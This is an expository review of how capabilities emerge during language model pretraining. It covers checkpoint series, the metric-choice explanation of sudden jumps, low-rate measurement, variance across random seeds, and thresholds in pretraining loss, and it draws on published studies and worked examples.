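# Measuring the emergence of capabilities during language model pretraining: phase transitions, loss and probes

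## Checkpoints, loss and the meanings of emergence

Pretraining is the first stage in making a language model, in which a neural network processes hundreds of billions or trillions of words and learns to predict what comes next. Much of what the finished model can do comes from this stage. Some abilities improve steadily during training, while others seem to appear suddenly, with the model scoring at chance on a task for much of training and then well above chance soon after. Researchers try to date and explain these gains using statistics of the network's internals, its error on the training text, or classifiers that extract information from its intermediate states. They don't yet know whether any internal measure changes before the ability shows, or whether such a measure provides information beyond the error curve, which developers already track.

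### Next-token prediction and the loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. In a transformer, the design behind all the models discussed here, the weights form a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, and every layer adds something to that vector. A layer's attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block (an MLP) then processes each position on its own. The vector that leaves a layer is the hidden state at that position. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, write the two additions made by layer ℓ as

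$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(h_{\ell-1})), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(h'_\ell))$$

where LN is a normalisation that rescales the vector. After the last layer the model multiplies the final hidden state h with a separate vector w for each token in the vocabulary. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, call the table of these vectors the readout. The product h · w is the token's logit, and a softmax (exponentiate each logit, then divide by the sum) turns the logits into probabilities.

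The pretraining loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the text. For a text of N tokens it is the average negative log-probability of the token that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

If the model gives "are" a probability of 0.2 after "The keys to the cabinet", that token contributes −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, to the sum. If later training raises the probability to 0.5, the contribution falls to 0.69. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power L and so carries the same information.

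Because L is an average over all tokens, a large improvement on a few of them can be invisible in the overall loss. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on some particular skill, and that the model goes from giving those tokens a probability of 0.01 to giving them 0.9. The loss on each of them drops by 4.5, but the overall loss drops by only 0.00045, which is too small to notice on a plot. Liu and colleagues discuss the more extreme hypothesis that the smooth loss curve is the sum of very many small, discrete gains.

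### Models saved in mid-training

Developers who release a model usually publish only the finished weights, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) points out. Studying how capabilities form requires checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that public series of checkpoints have made the systematic study of training possible.

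The most used series is Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI built for this purpose. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, on the Pile, a public collection of English text. They then trained all eight again on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. The smallest model has 6 layers with 8 attention heads each, and the largest has 36 layers with 40 heads each. Within each set of eight, all models are trained on the same text in the same order, so differences between sizes at a given point in training are not due to the data. Training on the original Pile stops before one full pass, so the training loss is measured on text that is new to the models, except for repeated documents.

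A training step is one update of the model's weights. In Pythia, each step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, regardless of model size. That is 2,097,152 tokens per step, or 299.9 billion over 143,000 steps. The team saved 154 checkpoints of each model's weights, at step 0, at each power of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps from step 1,000.

The other main series comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *OLMo* (2024) released models of 1 and 7 billion weights, with more than 500 checkpoints at intervals of 1,000 steps. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 followed, with larger models and far longer runs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and the release of all intermediate checkpoints. The smallest OLMo 2 is the easiest to compare with Pythia. It has 16 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, according to Ai2's *OLMo 2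 0425 1B* model card. Pythia's 1-billion-weight model has the same depth and width but saw about a thirteenth of the text.

Interpreting a step number requires knowing how many tokens are in each step. At step 10,000, the first 1-billion-parameter OLMo had trained on 41 billion tokens, according to the checkpoint list in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), while the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had trained on 21 billion. The table converts steps to tokens for the newer models, using the final step counts in Ai2's *OLMo* code repository and the Olmo 3 checkpoints listed in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026).

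| Model | Tokens per step | Tokens in 1,000 steps | Steps in the main stage | Tokens in the main stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, every size | 2.1 million | 2.1 billion | 143,000 | 0.3 trillion |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2.1 million | 2.1 billion | 1,907,359 | 4.0 trillion |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.2 million | 4.2 billion | 928,646 | 3.9 trillion |
| OLMo 2 13B | 8.4 million | 8.4 billion | 596,057 | 5.0 trillion |
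| Olmo 3 7B | 4.2 million | 4.2 billion | 1,413,814 | 5.9 trillion |
| Olmo 3 32B | 8.4 million | 8.4 billion | 656,000 | 5.5 trillion |

### How finely a change can be dated

The onset of a measure is the first checkpoint at which it crosses a stated threshold. The crossing happened between that checkpoint and the previous one, and analyzing the saved weights cannot locate it more precisely.

Checkpoint spacing matters most early in training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) summarises an earlier study of 34 transformers, in which every model with more than one layer changed abruptly at around 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, as induction heads formed. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it. If the same window holds for Pythia, it runs from about step 1,200 to step 2,400 and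 contains only one checkpoint, at step 2,000. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which was saved every 1,000 steps, the window would end before the first checkpoint after step 0.

The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had even sparser early checkpoints in practice. Ai2 later reran the first 37,000 steps from the same starting weights and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Ai2's model card, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, lists only steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 as common to the two runs, which suggests that the official run has no public checkpoints between those steps. Each gap spans 21 billion tokens. Pythia, with the same number of tokens per step, has 19 checkpoints between steps 0 and 10,000. The second OLMo run provides checkpoints within the gaps, but it isn't an exact copy of the official run, because large training runs do not repeat exactly even from identical weights.

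Researchers also save computation by using only some of the available checkpoints. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) uses 18 of Pythia's checkpoints, with none between steps 50,000 and 100,000. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses 20, with none between 64,000 and 128,000. Biderman and colleagues reported that after step 65,000, in models with at least 2.8 billion weights, accuracy on a task starts to correlate with how often the relevant terms occur in the training text. With either of these smaller sets of checkpoints, researchers could date that change only to within 100 billion tokens or more.

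Lead time is the amount of training between the onset of an internal measure and the later onset of a capability, so it combines the uncertainty in both onsets. Suppose the internal measure crosses its threshold at checkpoint a and the capability at checkpoint b, and let a⁻ and b⁻ be the checkpoints just before them. The true lead then lies between b⁻ − a and b − a⁻. With onsets at Pythia's steps 3,000 and 4,000, the apparent lead is 1,000 steps, but the true lead could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 2,000 steps, or 4.2 billion tokens. When both onsets fall on the same checkpoint, even their order is unknown. These bounds assume clean curves; noisy scores may cross a threshold by chance. A single run may also be unrepresentative, which is why some groups repeat training with several random seeds.

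### Three meanings of emergence

In everyday use, an emergent capability is one that was absent and then appears. Researchers use the word for capabilities that appear as model size increases, as training proceeds, or as loss falls, and a result about one of these does not carry over to the others.

The best-known definition of emergence comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), who in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* counted an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, call this the definition most used in academic work. In plots of these abilities, each point is a separate, finished model, placed by its number of weights or by its training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs).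 On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models score close to zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOPs (13 billion weights) and then improve sharply; LaMDA, a Google model family, does so at about 10²³ FLOPs (68 billion). On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was responsible. Wei and colleagues note that PaLM, a later model with a broadly similar design, scored above chance at 540 billion weights.

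"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" notes that the scale at which an ability appears is not a fixed property of that ability. On 14 tasks, PaLM with 62 billion weights scored above chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, perhaps because PaLM was trained on better data. The paper also acknowledges that a strict scoring rule can make steady progress look like a jump, an objection that others have since developed much further.

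Emergence over training time concerns successive checkpoints of one model. Liu and colleagues define the emergence time of a task as the first checkpoint at which accuracy exceeds a fixed threshold. They tracked 91 small tasks in nine models from four families. Copying emerged first, followed by simple string operations and fact extraction, and multi-step arithmetic emerged late. The order was similar across models, with a mean rank correlation of 0.81. It was no longer consistent when they instead dated each task by the point at which a model reached a set fraction of its own best score, probably because a model whose best score is 10% reaches half of that at 5%, when it can hardly do the task. An onset is therefore always relative to a task, a metric and a threshold. They report a time resolution of roughly 20 billion tokens, which is fine enough to rank tasks over a long run but too coarse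 to date anything within Pythia's first 9,000 steps.

Capabilities can be plotted against loss instead of compute. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, whatever its size and however long it trained. Wei and colleagues plotted scores on MMLU, a 57-subject multiple-choice exam, against perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles for two model families, Gopher and Chinchilla. The curves looked much like those against compute, because perplexity and compute were closely correlated in these models. They need not be in general. Checkpoints weaken the correlation, since a small model late in training can have the same loss as a large model early on, and researchers can then test whether the two have the same capabilities. The comparison is fair only if loss is measured on the same text, and it is harder to interpret across model families because their training data differ.

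The three meanings do not always apply together. Induction heads emerge abruptly during training, but among models with two or more layers they are not emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense, because the small models form them too. Conversely, a capability that only large models reach may develop gradually during each large model's training. The term-frequency correlation in Pythia appears late in training and only in the larger models.

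### What each account claims, and what a forecast would need

The literature offers three accounts of sudden gains in capability. The phase-transition account holds that a capability appears when many parts of the network reorganise together over a short stretch of training, and that some statistic of the network's internals should change when they do. Few studies test whether these changes meet the conditions for a phase transition in the physicists' sense. The loss account holds that models with equal pretraining loss have roughly equal capabilities whatever their size, and that some tasks stay at chance until the loss falls below a particular value. The probing account holds that a model's hidden states can carry the information a task requires before its outputs use it. For example, He and colleagues tested Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model at step 1,000 and found that, after "The keys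 to the cabinet", it gives the wrong "is" a higher probability than "are". When they decode the same hidden state with the readout from the end of training, "are" has the higher probability. If a measure of the internals changed before the test scores did, and the lead was longer than the gap between checkpoints, a developer could in principle anticipate a capability while its test scores were still at chance.

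These accounts can all be true of the same capability. A model's hidden states might reorganise abruptly, at a predictable loss, some time before its outputs change. Researchers cannot detect this from benchmark curves alone, which is part of the reason Berti and colleagues favour a stricter standard from complexity science. Under that standard, a capability is most convincingly emergent when researchers can identify a compact internal mechanism that produces it.

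Kendiukhov argues that developers who monitored a model's internals for precursors of an unwanted capability could intervene during training, whereas today they mostly examine the finished model. To serve as a warning, a measure has to change before the capability appears, including in new runs and at other model sizes, and it must not change when no capability follows. It also has to predict the capability better than the loss curve does. If the measure always changes at the same loss, a developer can make the same forecast from the loss without the extra work of analyzing the internals.

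A method can also predict learning curves well without being able to forecast new capabilities. Liu and colleagues predicted the learning curves of held-out composite tasks from the similarity of the tasks' internal representations, and explained 68 to 84% of the variance on average, depending on the model. But they extracted those representations only from prompts that a model had answered correctly. The method therefore needs a model that can already do the task, and cannot be used to forecast a capability that no available model has yet.

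## How smooth improvement can produce a sudden rise in scores

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) developed Wei and colleagues' caveat about strict scoring rules into a general explanation. They argue that many reported cases of emergence with model size come from the researchers' choice of metric, while the models' per-token error rate fell smoothly.

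### From single tokens to whole answers

The argument begins with the loss, which falls smoothly as the models in a family get larger. For illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues use a power law,

$$L(n) = \left(\frac{n}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

where n is the number of weights and c is a constant, though any smooth decline would do. The probability of the right token, p = e^(−L), therefore rises smoothly as well. Now suppose that the answer to a task is m tokens long, and that researchers count it as correct only if every token is right. This scoring rule is called exact match. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a correct answer is

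$$p^m = e^{-mL(n)}$$

The table works this out for a ten-token answer.

| Probability of each right token | Loss per token | Chance that all ten are right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

For ten-token answers, raising the per-token probability from 0.50 to 0.70 adds less than three percentage points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.70 to 0.90 adds 32 points. The expected number of wrong tokens falls by two each time, but on a plot of exact match, the capability seems to be absent and then to appear. Answer length alone can also move the onset. If onset is defined as getting half of all answers correct, it occurs at a per-token probability of 0.93 for ten-token answers and 0.993 for 100-token answers.

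The curve p^m is steep but continuous. It looks like a jump mainly when researchers test only a few widely spaced model sizes. Errors on different tokens aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but assuming independence still produces curves that look much like the published ones.

Multiple-choice accuracy has an actual step, because a question scores 0 until the right option becomes the most probable one, and 1 from then on. Schaeffer and colleagues propose replacing it with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the ideal value (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). This score changes gradually as the probabilities do. For longer answers they propose token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the output. This is roughly m(1 − p), so it changes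 in proportion to the per-token error rate.

### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the explanation on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which was then available in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion weights. The models had to multiply two two-digit numbers or add two four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance rose sharply with size when the answer had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^m predicts. This is good evidence that the metric shaped the published curves, but four sizes are too few to show how smooth the improvement was between them, especially as the largest model is 26 times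 the size of the next.

Their survey of BIG-Bench, a benchmark with at least 220 tasks, covers more models. They divided the range of a model family's scores by the typical change in score between neighbouring sizes, which gives a high value when one large change stands out among small ones. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any emergence with size by this measure. Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92% of the claims in a hand-annotated list of claimed emergent abilities. That percentage also depends on how often BIG-Bench uses the two metrics, since more claims will involve a metric that is used more often. They ran a more direct test on LaMDA, whose outputs were public. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped with size, the jump disappeared when they used the Brier score instead.

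Some claims of sudden improvement may also be due to chance. The paper's counts of BIG-Bench tasks, metrics and model families multiply to about 90,000 combinations, though the paper gives the total as about a million. With that many combinations, a few would probably show a jump by luck.

The researchers also deliberately produced jumps in the scores of vision models, where nobody had reported any. The average squared error of small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers scored the networks by the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters and digits by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly. These experiments show that the choice of metric alone can create a jump,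 but not how many of the jumps reported for language models arose this way.

### Success rates too low for the test set

A test of 100 questions cannot reliably detect a success rate below 1%. In the ten-token example, a model with p = 0.50 has about a 0.1% chance of answering a question fully correctly, so it gets all 100 wrong about nine times in ten. If its success rate had just risen tenfold, from 0.01%, it would most likely have scored zero both before and after the rise.

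Hu, Liu and colleagues measured such low rates in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), using a method called PassUntil. For each question, they sampled answers from the model until r of them passed, with r as low as 1 or 2. They estimated the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of samples drawn, up to a limit of about 100,000. In a pilot on four small public models, most questions from two BIG-Bench tasks had at least one correct answer once the researchers drew enough samples.

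They then trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion weights. If the loss on each answer token follows a power law, the success rate should follow

$$\text{success rate} = e^{-a n^{-b}}$$

with constants a and b, which is the same product of token probabilities as before. A plot of log(−log(success rate)) against log n is then a straight line, and it was close to straight on three tasks. From the models with up to 1.5 billion weights, Hu and colleagues predicted the scores of the 2.4-billion-weight models. Their best prediction was for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where they forecast 5.987% and measured 5.990%. Their other three errors were 1.7%, 2.9% and 19% of the measured value. The largest was on Emoji Movie, a film-guessing task that researchers often cite as emergent with size, although 0.31% instead of 0.26% is still close for a score that a normal test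 would round to zero.

Some tasks did not follow this law even when measured with better resolution. Of eight tasks that require a model to pick up unusual patterns from examples in its prompt, five showed success growing faster than the law allows, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. The other three lacked usable estimates for the smallest models, which failed even with 100,000 samples per question. The need to get many steps right in a long answer does not explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if every step of a task follows the power law, with its own rate of improvement, the combined curve can bend only towards slower growth. They suggest that a model contains several circuits that can solve the task, and that one which improves faster with model size eventually takes over. A two-circuit curve fits the data better, but it has more free constants, the tests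 had only 20 questions per task, and Hu and colleagues describe their own validation as superficial.

Hu and colleagues also disagree with the advice to change the metric. A smoother metric does not explain why exact match rose suddenly, and exact match may be what people care about, since a program that is 95% right can still fail to run. Schaeffer and colleagues partly concede this, writing that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences. PassUntil keeps the strict metric and measures it more finely, but it works only on tasks where guessing scores zero. On a four-option question, a random guess passes a quarter of the time, which hides the small improvements PassUntil is meant to detect.

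### The probability of the wrong options

Multiple-choice scores can stay flat for a different reason, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced step by step in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* The calculation starts with the log-probability the model gives the correct option, out of everything it could have written. Exponentiating this gives a probability, and dividing that by the total probability of the listed options gives the correct option's share. The answer counts as correct if this share is larger than that of every wrong option.

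Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct option out of four. Its answer is correct if the three wrong options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has the remaining 0.6. The correct option has the same probability in both cases, so that probability alone does not determine the score.

The same effect can produce a plateau followed by a jump. Suppose the correct option's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.10 and then to 0.20 as training compute grows, while the most likely wrong option's rises from 0.02 to 0.15 and then to 0.19. Accuracy on this question is 0, 0 and then 1, even though the correct option's probability rose tenfold between the first two measurements.

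Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) measured how much information is lost at each step from log-probability to accuracy, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. For every question, they calculated the correlation between the score and training compute. The data included intermediate checkpoints, so compute varied with both model size and training time. On ARC Challenge, a science benchmark, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct option. Only about 40% did when the score was that option's probability divided by the total probability of the listed options, and correlations were lower still when the score was accuracy. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

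The Brier score did not restore the lost correlation, because it also depends on the wrong options. This limits the remedy from the 2023 paper, because a smooth metric can still be hard to forecast. Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem either, since a shift of probability between two wrong options matters only if one of them is close to overtaking the right one. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of every option on every question. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, which might help, but for a given probability of the right option, the probabilities of the wrong ones vary by several orders of magnitude.

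### Runs that differ only in the random seed

Most plots of capability against model size show one training run per size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds at each size, differing only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. In one task, small transformers learned to add numbers with the digits in reverse order. They trained on sums of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit sums. With 200 seeds per size, the scores at many sizes were bimodal, meaning that they fell into two clusters, one of runs that had learned a method that works at any length and one of runs that had not.

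Bimodal scores can make a smooth trend look like a jump. Suppose that successful runs score 0.90 and failed ones 0.05, and that the share of successful runs is 30%, 45% and 60% at three successive sizes. The average score rises gradually from 0.31 to 0.43 to 0.56, but the most common score jumps from 0.05 to 0.90 between the last two sizes. A researcher who trains one model per size will probably see a jump somewhere. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the most common score jumped at a particular width or depth, while the average and the share of successful runs mostly changed gradually. By choosing the seed, they could get either a smooth curve or a sudden one from the same architecture and data.

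One abrupt change was that a cluster of successful runs appeared in the distribution at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer. No smaller model succeeded. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs at that size still failed, so someone with a single run per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

Changing the metric did not remove the two clusters. For addition, the researchers replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token of each answer, which varies continuously, and the scores remained bimodal. They found the same on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, with Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained models from Alibaba. Training many large models from scratch would have cost too much, so they reset the last attention layer and the readout of the half-billion-weight model 80 times and continued training on news text mixed with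 MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU data, some runs scored near zero and others at 25% or above. The loss on the MMLU answers was also clearly bimodal (p < 0.001), but the training loss of the 80 runs had a single peak, so a developer could not have used it to tell which runs had acquired the skill.

The MMLU result is narrow because the clusters differed mostly in whether a run had relearned the answer format after a partial reset, which ordinary pretraining does not include. Random guessing scores 25%, so a score near zero means that the model did not produce a valid option at all. *PolyPythias* (2025) studied full pretraining runs, adding 45 to the Pythia series for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found training largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Strong bimodality may be limited to particular skills in models that are only just large enough to learn them.

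Randomness across seeds also explains jumps between model sizes better than jumps during training. Each point on a curve of score against size comes from a separate run, so the curve can jump because one run had a luckier seed than the run before it. Successive checkpoints come from the same run, so if a capability appears suddenly between two of them, either something in that run changed quickly or the metric made a slow change look quick.

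### What a smooth metric leaves open

The metric objection shows that a sudden rise in exact match or multiple-choice accuracy is not, by itself, evidence of a sudden change in the model. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo write that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but they explicitly do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

Their paper is about model size, but the arithmetic applies equally to checkpoints, because p can rise with training time as well as with size. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) dated each task's onset in two ways: by accuracy, and by when the log-probability of the correct answer was halfway between its initial and final values. The accuracy onset always came later, by a factor of 3 to 15 in training time. The choice of metric therefore affects any claim about how far ahead of a capability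 an internal measure changes. In models of 405,000 and 1.8 million weights, RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions the hidden states use, changed before the accuracy onset on every hard task. When the onset was instead set at a quarter of the rise in log-probability, RankMe changed first on none of them.

Log-probability doesn't necessarily show the true onset. At the halfway point the models in that study typically answered 0 to 15% of questions correctly. A model's log-probability can improve because it has learned something easier than the task. For example, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens starts with a loss of about 10.8 on each digit of a sum. Once it has learned only that sums consist of digits, and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, that loss is 2.3. Almost four fifths of the possible improvement has then happened before the model has learned any addition.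 If a circuit for carrying digits formed abruptly after that, a plot of the loss would show a long smooth decline with a small drop near the end.

Averaging can also hide abrupt changes, since a smooth loss curve may be the sum of many small, sudden gains. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that such gains occur throughout training. They split the change in loss by direction in the model's weight space and group the training examples whose losses change together. In both synthetic arithmetic and English text, they found groups of related examples with breakthroughs that were not visible in the total loss.

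Some sudden changes still appear with continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on MMLU starts to improve once the pretraining loss drops below a threshold. The improvement appears in all three metrics tested: accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score, an error measure that falls as performance improves. For grammar, *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) finds that the gap between the log-probabilities of a correct and an incorrect sentence generally widens while accuracy rises. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes models that switch back and forth between ways of answering during pretraining, and the switching still appears when the score is a difference in probabilities.

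Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of sudden improvement but not others. They consider it an open question which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism. Finding a metric that improves smoothly cannot answer it, because the same smooth curve could come from one circuit that formed slowly or from many that each formed suddenly.

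## Pretraining loss as a threshold for capabilities

A model's size is a poor guide to how well it predicts text, because developers can train a small model for longer or on better data. For example, Meta's 13-billion-weight LLaMA outperforms the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on MMLU, although its training took less compute. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and three colleagues therefore plotted capabilities against pretraining loss. They argue that capabilities depend on loss, whatever the model's size.

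### One curve for models of different sizes

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights, the two smaller ones on 3 trillion tokens and the largest on 2.5 trillion. All three used the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), basic architecture and mix of text, with four English tokens for every Chinese one. About every 43 billion tokens, the team tested a checkpoint on twelve benchmarks covering six kinds of task, each in English and Chinese: general-knowledge questions, everyday reasoning about what happens next, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exams, and maths word problems.

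On plots of score against loss, the three models' checkpoints fell on a single curve for each benchmark. At a loss of about 2.00, for example, two models of different sizes had indistinguishable scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. On plots of score against training compute, most benchmarks had a separate curve for each model.

The table gives the correlation between score and loss for eight of the twelve benchmarks. A Spearman correlation of −1 means that the score rises every time the loss falls, and a Pearson correlation of −1 means that the points lie on a straight line.

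| Benchmark | Task | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | −0.996 | −0.994 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday reasoning | −0.996 | −0.994 |
| RACE | Reading comprehension | −0.977 | −0.963 |
| WinoGrande | Pronouns | −0.978 | −0.988 |
| MMLU | Exams, English | −0.804 | −0.903 |
| C-Eval | Exams, Chinese | −0.831 | −0.884 |
| GSM8K | Maths problems, English | −0.975 | −0.874 |
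| GSM8K-Chinese | Maths problems, Chinese | −0.948 | −0.829 |

High correlations are weak evidence on their own, since any two quantities that improve during training will correlate strongly. The overlap between models of different sizes is stronger evidence, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model reaches a given loss much later in training than a 32-billion-parameter one.

Developers reduce the size of the weight updates over the course of training, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run differs from a model whose training was planned to end there. Du and colleagues therefore trained another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion weights, each to the end of its own schedule of 33 to 500 billion tokens. The finished models again fell largely on common curves.

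The pattern also appeared in models that other groups had trained. Du and colleagues read scores and losses for four sizes of LLaMA off the plots in Meta's paper, and most points followed one trend on each of six benchmarks. But during the first 10% of its training, the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. Du and colleagues suggest that Meta may have smoothed the curves, which would distort the early points most, but they could not check this without the checkpoints. Checkpoints from Pythia models of different sizes fell on the same curve on each of the six benchmarks.

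### Four benchmarks with a threshold near 2.2

On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell, starting from the highest losses measured. On the other four, MMLU, C-Eval and the two versions of GSM8K, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. The 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on these four, presumably because their loss never fell far enough.

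Scores on RACE rose from the start, unlike those on MMLU, and Du and colleagues suggest that this is because MMLU is harder. RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, whereas MMLU requires knowledge from school and professional subjects. An unfamiliar test format is unlikely to be the reason, because both tests use multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples in the prompt. Du and colleagues do not explain why exams and maths problems in two languages should share a threshold.

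They go on to define emergence in terms of loss. An ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. If chance performance counts as zero, the score on such an ability is

$$\text{score}(L) = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where η is the threshold and f increases as the loss L falls. The formula does not require a jump. If f starts from zero at the threshold, the curve has a bend there but no gap, which matches the gradual improvement that Du and colleagues observed.

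Combining this definition with a scaling law shows why the same ability can also appear to emerge with model size. For a fixed amount of training text, the loss of a model with N weights is roughly

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where N₀ and α are constants and L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach on that much text. The loss falls below η once N exceeds N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α). Suppose that η is 2.2, α is 0.3 and L∞ is 1.7. The ability then appears at about 10 N₀ weights. With less training text L∞ might be 1.9, and the ability would appear only at about 55 N₀. If L∞ were above 2.2, no model would have the ability, however large. A fixed threshold in loss can therefore correspond to very different thresholds in size, which may be part of the reason that LaMDA and PaLM gained abilities at different sizes.

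Du and colleagues also tested whether the threshold was an effect of the metric. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct option stayed at chance until the same loss and then rose. The Brier score, an error measure, was already falling before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this early decline is not evidence of improvement at the task. On a four-option exam, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 0.25 has a score of 0.75, although neither uses the question. On this reading, a decline towards 0.75 shows only that a model has stopped favouring particular letters, and a score must be below 0.75 to be evidence of knowledge. The models' scores fell below 0.75 near the same loss threshold.

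Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the smooth Brier curves that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo published for four BIG-Bench tasks. They suspect, based on a guess about how the scores were calculated, that the scores were divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest model did better than uninformed guessing, which would support emergence.

Du and colleagues report continuous metrics only for the two exams. For GSM8K, they report exact match on a final answer that takes several steps to reach, so the strict scoring could still account for the flat part of the curve. The correlations give some reason to suspect this. Across the same checkpoints, the Spearman correlation is −0.975 for GSM8K but only −0.804 for MMLU. Guessing scores almost nothing on GSM8K, so a rise from, say, 0.5% to 1.5% would look flat on a plot but still put the checkpoints in the right order. Some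 of the improvement may therefore have begun before the loss reached 2.2.

The evidence for the threshold also comes from a single series of models. Du and colleagues found similar turning points on three BIG-Bench tasks, but with the same three models. Pythia could not be used to check the result because even its largest model stays at chance on MMLU and GSM8K. LLaMA's checkpoints could not be used either, because Meta did not release them.

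### Why the threshold differs between model families

The value 2.2 is an average loss per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer divides text. If tokens average four bytes, a loss of 2.2 per token is 0.55 per byte. With a tokenizer whose tokens average 4.5 bytes, a model that predicted the same text equally well would have a loss of about 2.5 per token. To correct for this, researchers can convert the loss to bits per byte by dividing it by ln 2 times the average number of bytes per token.

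Differences in training data are harder to correct for. Suppose two models both have a loss of 1.4 on code and 2.6 on prose. If code makes up half of one model's training text and a fifth of the other's, their overall losses are 2.0 and 2.36. The two models could be equally capable yet fall on opposite sides of the 2.2 threshold. Du and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest measuring the loss of different models on a shared public text, with a correction for vocabulary size.

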